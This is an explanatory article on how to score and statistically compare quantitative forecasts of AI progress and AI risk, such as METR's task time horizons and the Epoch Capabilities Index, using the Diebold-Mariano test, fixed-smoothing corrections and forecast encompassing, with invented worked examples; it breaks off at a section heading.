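# Testing quantitative models of AI progress and AI risk when outcomes arrive slowly

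## What do models of AI progress predict, and why do the answers come slowly?

Quantitative models of AI progress turn measurements of AI systems, or assumptions about how AI research works, into forecasts. Some forecast how capable the best systems will be at a given date. Others predict when AI will reach a milestone, such as being able to do all the coding at an AI company, or estimate the probability of a harm, such as a serious cyberattack carried out with AI. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe that such models increasingly shape expectations and investment, but that the field lacks resolved forecasts (those whose outcomes are known) to check the models against.

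People in this field also call an AI system a "model". Here, "model" means the forecasting calculation and "system" means the AI itself.

### Trend models

A trend model extends a curve through past measurements into the future. The best-known example uses the task time horizon, a measure from METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A system's task time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes to do it, that the system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. The horizon measures task difficulty, and the system usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

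Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly from software work, that take people anywhere from a second to about 30 hours. They timed skilled people on most of the tasks, estimated the length of the rest, and then ran each AI system about eight times on every task. For each system they fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the probability of success to the human time *t*:

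P(success) = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

The fit gives each system a value for β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and for *h*, the task time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so the predicted success rate is 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic system from early 2025, had a 50% task time horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. The curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so it also implies a success rate of about 20% on four-hour tasks.

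Kwa and colleagues made the forecast in a separate step, by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of each system's task time horizon against its release date, for 13 systems from 2019 to 2025. The line implied that the horizon doubled every 212 days, or grew about 3.3 times a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days for the doubling time. Extended forward, it reached tasks of one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, stress that release dates play no part in fitting the logistic curves. The estimation method therefore did not build in the exponential growth that METR found in the data.

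The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, rests on a similar curve but does without human times. It combines results from many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method:

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of system *m*, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and α_b is the benchmark's slope, or how quickly scores on it rise with capability. Ho and colleagues estimated all these numbers together from 1,324 scores, covering 179 systems and 38 benchmarks. No system had a score on every benchmark, but enough systems had benchmarks in common to place them all on one scale. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so they were set by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of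 1. On that scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, which gives predicted WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. On a benchmark with the same slope and a difficulty of 2, the predicted scores are 40% and 66%, so the same gain in capability adds about 26 points there, compared with 10 on WinoGrande.

The capability of frontier systems, those that set a record when they were released, rose by about 0.55 units a year, with an interval of 0.45 to 0.67 (the public index rescales these units). The ECI trend model extends this rise in a straight line, but whether a straight line still fits is in dispute. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (2026), METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's in-house version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

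### Structural models, judgement forecasts and risk models

A structural model derives progress from assumed causes, such as computing power, research labour and automation. A current example is the AI Futures Model, built by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. The model starts from METR's trend and adds a guess about the task time horizon at which AI could replace an AI company's entire coding staff. It then adjusts the trend downward for slower growth in computing power or the research workforce, and upward for AI's own contribution to research. Later stages cover research taste (the skill of choosing which experiments to run) and the self-improvement that might follow full automation. Running the model many times with different parameter values produces a spread of dates for each milestone.

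Such a model can answer questions that a trend line cannot, such as what happens if chip production stalls. But it needs many parameters, and its builders could take only some of the values from data and had to guess the rest. In November 2026, the group moved its predicted dates earlier. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), judged this update to be in the right direction, though he put the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 lower than the group did.

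Researchers gather judgement forecasts from people through surveys, prediction markets and tournaments, where organisers rank many forecasters by their scores on the same questions. In the large 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some judgement forecasts can be checked much sooner. The essay *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* records one made when the best system, Claude Opus 4.5, had a measured task time horizon of about five hours. The forecast for the end of 2026 had a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40.

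A risk model gives the probability or expected size of a harmful event, usually by multiplying several estimates. Suppose criminals make 200 AI-assisted attacks on an industry in a year, each with a 1% chance of success, and a successful attack costs $5 million. The expected loss is then $10 million a year. Estimating how those inputs change as AI improves is the hard part. In a project that Kwa and colleagues cite, Murray and colleagues asked cybersecurity experts to relate scores on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking exercises, to a system's ability to develop malware on its own.

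The AI Futures Model uses METR's trend as its starting point, and so did the 24-hour forecast. A fault in METR's measurements would introduce errors into several forecasts, including some that look independent.

### How to score a forecast

The forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast. For a quantity that grows exponentially, it makes sense to take base-2 logarithms first, so that errors are measured in doublings. If the forecast is 24 hours, an outcome of 48 hours is an error of +1 doubling and an outcome of 12 hours is an error of −1. In plain hours, the errors would be +24 and −12, so the first would count twice as much even though both outcomes differ from the forecast by a factor of two.

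A loss is a rule that turns an error into a penalty. Squared loss penalizes one miss of two doublings as much as four misses of one doubling, while absolute loss penalizes it as much as two. The choice of loss can change which model scores best, so it needs to be made before the outcomes are known.

Many forecasts of AI milestones are probabilities, and for these the two standard losses are the Brier score and the log score. The Brier score is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. In both cases lower is better. Here is how a forecast of 80% and a forecast of 60% fare on the same event:

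| | Brier, 80% | Brier, 60% | Log, 80% | Log, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| The event does not happen | 0.64 | 0.36 | 1.61 | 0.92 |

The Brier score and the log score diverge for forecasts near certainty. A forecaster who gives 99% to something that then fails to happen has a Brier score of 0.98 and a log score of 4.6. At 99.9%, the Brier score barely changes, but the log score rises to 6.9. This difference matters a good deal for risk models, whose probabilities are often close to zero.

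Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters get the best score, on average, by reporting what they believe. For the Brier score, if a forecaster believes that the probability is *q* and reports *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which equals *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The report doesn't affect the first term, and the second is smallest when *p* = *q*. Absolute error is not a proper scoring rule, because it rewards exaggeration. Someone who believes 70% and reports 70% has an expected absolute error of 0.42, and could cut it to 0.30 by reporting 100%.

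A set of forecasts is calibrated if events happen about as often as predicted, so that about 70% of the events given a probability of 70% happen. For quantities, a range from the 20th to the 80th percentile should contain the outcome 60% of the time. A forecaster can be calibrated without being informative about any particular case, by giving every question the long-run average frequency. Calibration is also slow to establish, because a small number of outcomes is weak evidence. If ten independent events each have a true probability of 70%, there is a 92% chance that between five and nine of them will happen, so a count of five doesn't prove that the forecaster was overconfident.

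### Code, assumptions and outcomes

Modellers use "validation" for three very different activities. One is checking that the code does what its writers intended, which takes care but doesn't require waiting for future outcomes. METR publishes its analysis code and data. In March 2026 it corrected a regularization mistake that had affected its measurements, according to the update log of *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts its estimates. Regularization is a setting that restrains extreme estimates.

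Another way to test a model is to check that its assumptions are plausible. METR's logistic curve assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on 228 tasks and 26 systems by allowing a nonlinear relationship. They found that difficulty hardly changes between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their estimates also did better on proper scoring rules for held-out tasks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) questioned the assumption that METR knows the human time for each task exactly. Allowing for error in those times changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The task time horizons themselves are far less certain, because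 a systematic error in human times as large as the variation between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3.

A model can have sound code and sensible assumptions and still produce a forecast that is wrong by a decade. Finding out whether it forecasts well requires comparing its predictions with outcomes, which is what "validation" means from here on.

The outcome also has to be the thing that the model predicted. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), compared task time horizons extrapolated from METR's trend with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolations were 33 times too long for OpenAI, after some of Naam's own adjustments, and 41 times too long for Google. Part of the gap arises because the measured length of a task depends on who does it. On a handful of METR's internal coding issues, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors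 took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Naam's comparison is a serious problem for reading METR's trend as a forecast of work inside an AI company, but it is a weak test of whether the trend predicts METR's own measurements.

### Why feedback is slow

The forecast horizon is the time between making a forecast and learning the outcome. The 2023 survey's median dates give a horizon of 24 years for machines that outperform humans at every task and 93 years for the full automation of labour, a date few of the respondents will live to see.

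Forecasts of rare events are slow to test, even when they cover the present. Suppose one risk model gives a catastrophe a 1% chance each year and another gives it a 0.1% chance. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is 90% under the first model and 99% under the second. Ten such years would therefore favour the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.1, although the two estimates differ tenfold.

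Forecasts of the capability trend are slow to test, even though new AI systems keep arriving, because a trend at the frontier gains a data point only when a system sets a record. Of the 33 systems in METR's original series, which ran from 2019 to November 2025, 17 set records, which is fewer than three a year. METR also does not measure every notable release. In mid-2026, its page still listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as having no estimate.

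A benchmark may also saturate before a forecast comes due. This happens when systems solve nearly all of it, so its scores no longer separate good systems from better ones. METR's tasks had begun to saturate by February 2026, when it estimated a task time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, pointed out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, which is 3.7 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at the pace METR was then measuring. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

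The 24-hour forecast was specific and due in less than a year, but the tasks that were supposed to settle it could no longer do so. Its median, and nearly all of its range of 15 to 40 hours, lie above the point at which METR stopped trusting its own measurements.

The usual remedy for saturation is to add harder tasks, which changes the quantity that people were forecasting. In January 2026 METR (2026) announced Time Horizon 1.1, which enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks. GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although none of these systems had changed. For systems released since 2023, the estimated doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131, which raises the implied growth from 4.6 times a year to 6.9 times. METR thought the new suite was an improvement and accepted a slight change in what it was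 estimating. That seems reasonable for an organisation whose job is to measure AI, but a forecaster who had predicted the old series perfectly would look much too cautious on the new one.

In November 2026, METR published another revision, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

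### Ten benchmarks, one surprise

Adding more benchmarks does not fully solve the problem, because one new system can settle dozens of forecasts at once. Suppose that two modellers each forecast the best score on ten benchmarks at the end of the year, one expecting fast progress and the other slow. A company then releases a system much better than most people expected, and all ten scores come in high. These results favour the first modeller, but they are not ten independent successes, because they all came from the release of one system.

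The effective sample size puts a number on this. It is the number of independent outcomes that would carry as much information as the correlated ones in hand. If *n* forecast errors all have the same variance, and every pair has correlation ρ, then the variance of their average is (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n* times the variance of a single error. With independent errors it would be 1/*n* times. Setting the two equal gives

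n_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With ten benchmarks and a correlation of 0.7, the effective sample size is 1.4. With a hundred benchmarks it is still 1.4, because it cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. Even at a correlation of 0.3, ten benchmarks are equivalent to only 2.7 independent outcomes.

Nobody knows the right value of ρ for AI benchmarks in general, and it depends on the forecasts as well as the tests, but there are reasons to expect it to be high. Ho and colleagues gave each system a single capability number. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, that number, together with the benchmark's difficulty and slope, accounted for 81% of the variation in scores on average. So a system that is unexpectedly capable will tend to beat expectations on nearly every benchmark. Switching to a different measure helps less than one would hope, because the same capability number accounts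 for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's task time horizons. A model that predicts both the ECI and the task time horizon correctly has therefore passed closer to one independent test than two.

Outcomes are also correlated over time. Suppose that a good year for data brings three record-setting systems, each with ten benchmark scores. If the correlation is 0.7 within each release and the releases are independent of one another, those 30 scores carry about as much information as four independent outcomes. The releases are probably not independent, because a modeller who underestimates the growth rate will predict scores that are too low in spring and even further below the actual results in autumn.

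## Has one model been more accurate than another, or was it luck?

When two models forecast the same outcomes, one will nearly always have a lower average loss, even if they are equally good. In 1995 the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published what became the standard test for telling a real difference from luck. It needs only the two sets of forecasts and the outcomes. Its main difficulty is that neighbouring results are often correlated, so the data contain less information than their number suggests. For the same reason, the 30 benchmark scores discussed earlier were equivalent to about four independent outcomes.

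### From eight losses to a p-value

Suppose models A and B each forecast the longest task time horizon on record at the end of every quarter for two years. The modellers agree in advance to measure errors in doublings and to use squared loss. The losses below are invented.

| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of A | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.675 |
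| Loss of B | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.275 |
| Loss differential *d* | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The loss differential is A's loss minus B's on the same outcome, so a positive number means A did worse. Taking the difference outcome by outcome removes much of the luck the models share, such as a quarter that was hard to predict.

The average differential is 0.4, and the null hypothesis is that its true value is zero. The average squared deviation of the eight differentials from 0.4 is 0.195. If the differentials are independent, the standard error of their average, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is √(0.195/8), or 0.156. The Diebold-Mariano statistic is the average divided by its standard error, 0.4/0.156 = 2.56. Under a normal distribution, the p-value is 0.010, which means that if the models were equally accurate on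 average, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur in 1% of samples.

With only eight outcomes, this p-value is too small. In 1997 David Harvey, Stephen Leybourne and Paul Newbold proposed two corrections. The first multiplies the statistic by

√[(*n* + 1 − 2*h* + *h*(*h* − 1)/*n*)/*n*]

where *n* is the number of outcomes and *h* is the number of periods between forecast and outcome. The second compares the result with Student's t distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails than the normal. For forecasts made one quarter ahead, the factor is √(7/8), or about 0.94. The statistic falls to 2.40 and the p-value rises to 0.048, so a result that looked strong is now borderline.

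A cruder check is to count how often each model had the lower loss. B did in six of the eight quarters, and eight flips of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven 29% of the time.

### Forecasts made a year ahead overlap

Now suppose the modellers made the same eight forecasts four quarters ahead. The forecast made in January 2025 comes due in January 2026, and the one made in April 2025 in April 2026. A surprise in the summer of 2025, such as an unexpectedly good system, affects the errors of both forecasts. Forecasts made one quarter apart share three of their four quarters of surprises, those made two quarters apart share two, and those made four quarters apart share none.

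If each quarter brings an independent surprise of the same typical size, the correlations between errors are 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and then zero. How much this affects the comparison depends on the loss. With squared loss, the loss differential can be written as

*d* = (*f*_B − *f*_A)(*e*_A + *e*_B)

where *f* is a forecast and *e* its error. If the two forecasts stay the same distance apart, the differentials are exactly as correlated as the errors, and eight of them have an effective sample size of only 2.4.

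The Diebold-Mariano test allows for this by replacing the plain variance with a long-run variance, which adds twice the sum of the first *h* − 1 autocovariances. These measure how the differentials vary together at gaps of one quarter, two quarters and so on. The test leaves out longer gaps because an ideal forecaster's errors would be uncorrelated at those gaps. Real forecasters' errors are often still correlated. For example, a trend model with too low a growth rate will keep missing in the same direction, however far apart its forecasts are.

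For *h* = 4 and *n* = 8, the Harvey-Leybourne-Newbold factor is about 0.56, so the raw statistic has to be nearly 1.8 times the critical value for significance. At *h* = 8 the factor is zero, so two years of quarterly outcomes cannot produce a significant result for forecasts made two years ahead.

The test can go badly wrong even with the correction. In the invented data the three autocovariances are 0.063, −0.054 and −0.101, so the long-run variance is 0.195 + 2(−0.0925) = 0.010. The corrected statistic is 6.3, with a p-value of 0.0004. Allowing for overlap should have weakened the evidence, but it made the evidence look overwhelming. Eight numbers are too few to estimate three autocovariances reliably, and here the estimates happened to cancel nearly all of the variance. If the seventh differential had been 0.9 instead of 0.8, the estimated variance would have been negative and the statistic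 undefined.

The estimated variance is often negative in small samples. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, simulated 10,000 comparisons for each of many settings, including samples of eight outcomes. When the simulated errors had no serial correlation, the estimate was negative in 7% of samples for forecasts two periods ahead, 28% for four periods and 42% for six.

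Diebold and Mariano suggested treating a negative variance estimate as zero, which automatically counts as a significant difference. For equally accurate forecasts made four periods ahead, Harvey and colleagues found that this rule produced false positives in 32% to 37% of samples, instead of the intended 10%. Counting every negative estimate as a non-significant result lowered the rate to between 9% and 14%, but also reduced the test's power, its chance of detecting a real difference.

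### Tests that allow for a poor variance estimate

Fixed-smoothing methods use wider critical values to allow for noise in the estimate of the long-run variance, which the usual theory treats as known. The two main versions are fixed-*b* and fixed-*m*. Fixed-*b* methods add up autocovariances, giving less weight to those at longer gaps. Fixed-*m* methods fit slow waves to the loss differentials and estimate the variance from the size of those waves, because slow movements make an average unreliable. The first wave completes one cycle over the sample, the second two, and so on. Each wave has a sine and a cosine part, so the test with *m* waves uses a t distribution with 2*m* degrees of freedom, and its variance estimate cannot be negative.

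A still simpler method cuts the sample into blocks, averages the differentials within each block and runs an ordinary t-test on the block averages. Here is how the methods compare on the same eight invented differentials:

| Forecasts made | Method | Statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter ahead | Original test | 2.56 | 0.010 |
| One quarter ahead | Harvey-Leybourne-Newbold | 2.40 | 0.048 |
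| Four quarters ahead | Harvey-Leybourne-Newbold | 6.32 | 0.0004 |
| Four quarters ahead | Fixed-*m*, two waves | 1.94 | 0.12 |
| Four quarters ahead | Fixed-*m*, one wave | 1.54 | 0.26 |
| Four quarters ahead | Two blocks of four quarters | 5.33 | 0.12 |

The two-block statistic looks large, but with one degree of freedom, a t statistic must exceed 12.7 to be significant at the 5% level. For forecasts made a year ahead, B looks better in these data, but the evidence is weak.

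In simulations by Harvey and colleagues with eight outcomes and forecasts four periods ahead, the one-wave test gave false positives in 8% to 9% of samples, close to the intended 10%. The two-wave test's rate ranged from 7% to 15%, and the test did worst when the errors were highly correlated. For forecasts one period ahead, which do not overlap, the Harvey-Leybourne-Newbold version was reliable and had more power than either of these tests, so it remains the better choice for those forecasts.

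The problem persists even with more outcomes than AI forecasters usually have. Shin and Schor (2026), in *ForeComp*, a software package for these tests, simulated 25 outcomes with forecasts made 12 periods ahead. The original test, run at the 5% level, gave false positives in about 35% of samples, compared with about 8% for a fixed-*b* version. With 75 outcomes, the rates were 16% and 5%. Coroneo and Iacone (2020), in *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics*, found a false positive rate of 13% for the standard test with 120 outcomes and strongly correlated errors, while the rate for fixed-smoothing tests stayed near 5%.

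Coroneo and Iacone also reassessed the forecasting record of the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a decades-old quarterly survey of economists about the US economy. They compared its forecasts with a naive rule that nothing will change. For current-quarter unemployment over the 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016, the standard test statistic was 2.83 in the survey's favour, which looks decisive. But the loss differential had a correlation of 0.67 from one quarter to the next, although the forecasts did not overlap. Accounting for this correlation reduced the statistic to 1.81, which was not significant even at the 10% level. They concluded that part of the survey's apparent advantage was spurious. A two-year record of AI forecasts is much shorter, so it can certainly mislead in the same way.

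Simulations in *Survey density forecast comparison in small samples* (Coroneo, Iacone and Profumo, 2024) confirmed that the same methods work for forecasts that give a whole probability distribution. This matters for AI because many forecasters publish percentiles as well as a median.

The more reliable tests are only slightly less powerful, according to Shin and Schor, but none of the tests had much power in small samples. In one of their settings, with a modest difference between the forecasts, no test detected the difference in more than 13% of samples of 75 outcomes. With 1,000 outcomes and forecasts made one period ahead, the best tests detected it in about 81% of samples.

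### The choice of loss can reverse the verdict

The test accepts almost any loss, so its answer depends on the one the modellers choose. Take four invented task time horizons of 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours:

| | Forecasts (hours) | Mean squared error in hours | Mean squared error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1, 2, 8, 16 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| Model B | 2, 4, 8, 24 | 16 | 0.09 |

Model A missed the first two outcomes by a factor of two. Model B was exactly right on the first three outcomes and 50% too high on the last. Model A is much more accurate when errors are measured in hours, but Model B is much more accurate when they are measured in doublings. The comparison in hours depends almost entirely on the last outcome, because the earlier numbers were much smaller.

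The raw scale also makes the test unreliable, which is another reason to use logarithms. The Diebold-Mariano test assumes that the loss differential has a stable mean and variance, but when task time horizons grow exponentially and percentage errors stay the same, squared errors in hours grow exponentially too. The latest outcome then outweighs all the earlier ones, however many there are. A planner who loses money in proportion to the error in hours may still have a reason to care about the raw scale, but should not expect a reliable p-value from it.

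For probability forecasts, the Brier score and the log score can disagree in the same way. Suppose that a confident forecaster gives 99.9% to each of 20 events, a cautious one gives 85% to each, and 19 of the events happen:

| | Average Brier score | Average log score |
|---|---|---|
| Confident forecaster (99.9%) | 0.050 | 0.35 |
| Cautious forecaster (85%) | 0.058 | 0.25 |

The confident forecaster wins on the Brier score and the cautious one on the log score. Both are proper scoring rules, so either ranking is valid, but the log score penalizes a very confident miss more heavily. If all 20 events had happened, the confident forecaster would have won on both scores. The Diebold-Mariano statistics are only about 0.5 for the Brier score and 0.4 for the log score, far from significant, because the single miss accounts for nearly all the variation in the loss differentials.

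The result can also depend on which version of the outcome data is used. Shin and Schor repeated an earlier comparison of the survey's current-quarter forecasts of economic growth with those of a simple statistical model. The survey's advantage had a p-value of 0.02 when the forecasts were scored against the first published growth figures, and 0.07 when they were scored against the figures available a quarter later. GPT-5's task time horizon rose by more than half when METR changed its task suite, so forecasters need to agree on the suite as well as the loss function before the results arrive.

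### Forecasts, methods and models

Diebold has since stressed that he and Mariano designed the test to compare forecasts, not models. It works even on forecasts that come from a survey or one person's judgement rather than a model. But such forecasts are scarce, and Hansen and Timmermann (2015) argue that the test would have had limited success if researchers could have used it only on them. Most users apply it to forecasts from models with estimated parameters.

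Comparing forecasts is different from comparing models, because one model can produce very different forecasts. For example, when METR changed its task suite, the two-year growth implied by an exponential trend rose from about 21-fold to about 48-fold. If a forecast based on the old suite is less accurate than a rival, the estimated growth rate may be wrong rather than the assumption of exponential growth. The less accurate forecast may also contain information that the more accurate one lacks, and tests of forecast encompassing are used to check for this.

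Giacomini and White (2003), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, proposed comparing forecasting methods, each made up of a model, a way of estimating its parameters and the stretch of data used to estimate them. A simple model that is slightly wrong can forecast better than a correct one with many parameters, because the forecaster has to estimate them all from limited data.

They also proposed a conditional test. The ordinary test checks whether the loss differential is zero on average, while theirs checks whether anything known when the forecasts were made predicts which one will do better. Two models can tie on average even if one is reliably better in some conditions and worse in others. For example, a trend model might do better while growth is steady, and a structural model that includes AI's contribution to research might do better once growth has begun to accelerate.

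Researchers run the test by multiplying each loss differential by a quantity known at the time of the forecast, such as the recent growth rate, and checking whether the average product differs from zero. They usually test the plain average of the loss differentials at the same time. In the published version of their paper, Giacomini and White (2006) added a two-step rule in which researchers first run the test and then, if it finds a predictable difference, choose the forecast for the next date based on current conditions.

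In the invented data, suppose that chips were in short supply when the modellers made their forecasts for quarters 4 and 5. The average differential is −0.3 in those two quarters and +0.63 in the other six. If that difference were significant, the rule would favour A during shortages and B otherwise. Two quarters are too few to establish that, and a modeller who looks through many conditions after seeing the results is likely to find one that seems to matter.

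Zhu and Timmermann (2020), in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, raised a more basic objection. With squared loss, two different forecasts have the same expected loss, given what is known today, only if the expected outcome is exactly halfway between them. If A forecasts 4 doublings and B forecasts 5, the expected outcome would have to be 4.5. If B's modeller then re-estimated a parameter and moved the forecast to 5.2, the expected outcome would have to be 4.6, but re-estimating a parameter has no effect on AI progress. Zhu and Timmermann conclude that the conditional null hypothesis, that the two expected losses are equal given current information, cannot generally be true, so a test with a large enough sample should reject it.

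They also found that the test's simplest version, which makes no allowance for serial correlation, is unreliable for checking whether two forecasts are equally accurate on average. In simulations with 100 outcomes and rare, very large surprises, it gave false positives in as many as 53% of samples when run at the 5% level. Splitting the data into two blocks cut this to 12%. AI progress may well have surprises of that kind, which is a reason to prefer the block method. This problem doesn't rule out asking when each forecast does better, but answering that takes far more outcomes than anyone has for AI.

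### Eight outcomes cannot show that two models are equal

A non-significant result is only weak evidence that two forecasts are equally accurate. Harvey and colleagues ran simulations in which one forecast's errors had 12 times the variance of the other's, so its typical error was about 3.5 times as large. With eight outcomes and forecasts made four periods ahead, the one-wave test missed this difference in 61% to 74% of samples, after they had set its false positive rate at exactly 10%. If the forecasts were equally accurate, the test would find no difference in 90% of samples. A non-significant result is therefore only 1.2 to 1.5 times as likely when the forecasts are equally accurate as when one has 12 times the error variance of the other.

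A confidence interval shows how uncertain the comparison is, which a report of "no significant difference" would hide. For the invented forecasts made a year ahead, the two-wave method gives a 95% interval of −0.17 to 0.97 for the average loss differential. That range runs from A being slightly better to B being better by more than A's entire average loss.

To show that two models are about equally good, modellers need to decide in advance what difference would be too small to matter, and collect enough data to rule out a larger one. Suppose they choose 0.1, a quarter of the difference in the invented data. If the models are equal, and the differentials vary as much as the invented ones do, modellers would need about 190 independent outcomes to have an 80% chance of ruling out a larger difference. With one outcome every three months, that would take 48 years. If the models make overlapping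 year-ahead forecasts that stay a constant distance apart, it would take about four times as long.

A large difference is easier to detect. If the true average differential were 0.4, about 13 independent outcomes would give an 80% chance of finding it. That assumes one comparison, chosen in advance and tested once. Checking every quarter, or picking the best of many models, produces extra false positives unless the test is adjusted for it.

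It also assumes that the outcomes are measured precisely. If METR's estimate is off by ε doublings, the squared-loss differential changes by 2ε times the distance between the two forecasts. Errors that average zero do not favour either model, but they add a lot of noise. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was 3.7 doublings wide, or a standard error of a little under one doubling. For two forecasts one doubling apart, measurement error of that size would by itself raise the number of independent outcomes needed from 13 to about 175.

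## Does one model contain information that the other lacks?

With squared loss, the Diebold-Mariano test uses the size of each error but not its direction. Direction matters because if two models tend to miss in opposite directions, combining their forecasts can cancel some of the error, even if one model is clearly worse.

The Diebold-Mariano statistic can't show whether mixing two models' forecasts would improve on the better model, because it depends only on their losses. In the eight invented quarters, B's average squared loss was 0.275 and A's was 0.675, and the same losses could have come from errors in either direction. If the two models had always missed in the same direction, mixing some of A into B would have made B worse. If they had always missed in opposite directions, a mixture with 38% of the weight on A would have cut the average loss to 0.03, about a ninth of B's.

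Econometricians say that one model encompasses another when the second model's forecasts add nothing useful once the first model's are known. B encompasses A in the first case but not in the second.

### The best weight on a second model

Bates and Granger worked out in 1969 how to weight two forecasts. Suppose that both models are unbiased, so their errors average zero. Call the standard deviations of the errors s1 and s2, and their correlation *r*. If the combined forecast puts weight λ on model 2 and 1 − λ on model 1, its mean squared error is

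(1 − λ)²s1² + λ²s2² + 2λ(1 − λ)*r*·s1·s2

Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives the best weight:

λ = (s1² − *r*·s1·s2) / (s1² + s2² − 2*r*·s1·s2)

The numerator is zero when *r* = s1/s2, and model 1 then encompasses model 2. If the correlation is lower, model 2 should get positive weight, however inaccurate it is. A correlation cannot exceed 1, so a less accurate model can never encompass a more accurate one.

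Suppose the two models have root mean squared errors of s1 = 1 and s2 = 1.5, and the correlation between their errors is 0.3. Model 2's mean squared error is then 2.25 times model 1's. The best combination still gives model 2 a weight of 0.55/2.35, or about 0.23. Its mean squared error is 0.87, which is 13% lower than model 1's.

Showing that this weight is not zero takes a lot of data. With *n* independent outcomes, the standard error of the estimated weight is √(0.87/(2.35*n*)), or about 0.61/√*n*. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the true weight has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero, which requires (2.8 × 0.61/0.234)², or about 53, outcomes. A one-sided test, which ignores negative weights, needs about 42. If the errors are normally distributed, the Diebold-Mariano test needs a similar number of outcomes, about 57, to show that model 1 is more accurate.

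The answer is very sensitive to the correlation:

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on model 2 | Cut in mean squared error | Independent outcomes needed (two-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 31% | 18 |
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 13% | 53 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 4% | 212 |
| 0.67 | 0 | none | no effect to find |
| 0.9 | −0.64 | 22% | 27 |

Model 2 gets a negative weight in the last row because, at a correlation of 0.9, its errors are mostly larger versions of model 1's. The gap between the two forecasts then shows which way both are probably wrong, and moving the combined forecast away from model 2's cancels part of the shared error. Most researchers rule out negative weights in advance, partly because this correction fails as soon as the correlation changes.

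Two models of AI progress will usually have highly correlated errors, because unexpectedly good or bad releases make both models wrong in the same direction. At a correlation of 0.9, the most accurate weighted average of their forecasts gives a model positive weight only if its typical error is less than 11% larger than the other's.

Collecting 53 independent outcomes takes about 13 years at one a quarter, and 53 years if forecasts are made a year ahead and do not overlap. Overlapping forecasts give outcomes faster, but they bring back the variance problem described earlier. Harvey and colleagues found that the estimated long-run variance is often negative in encompassing tests too.

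### Combining forecasts without proof

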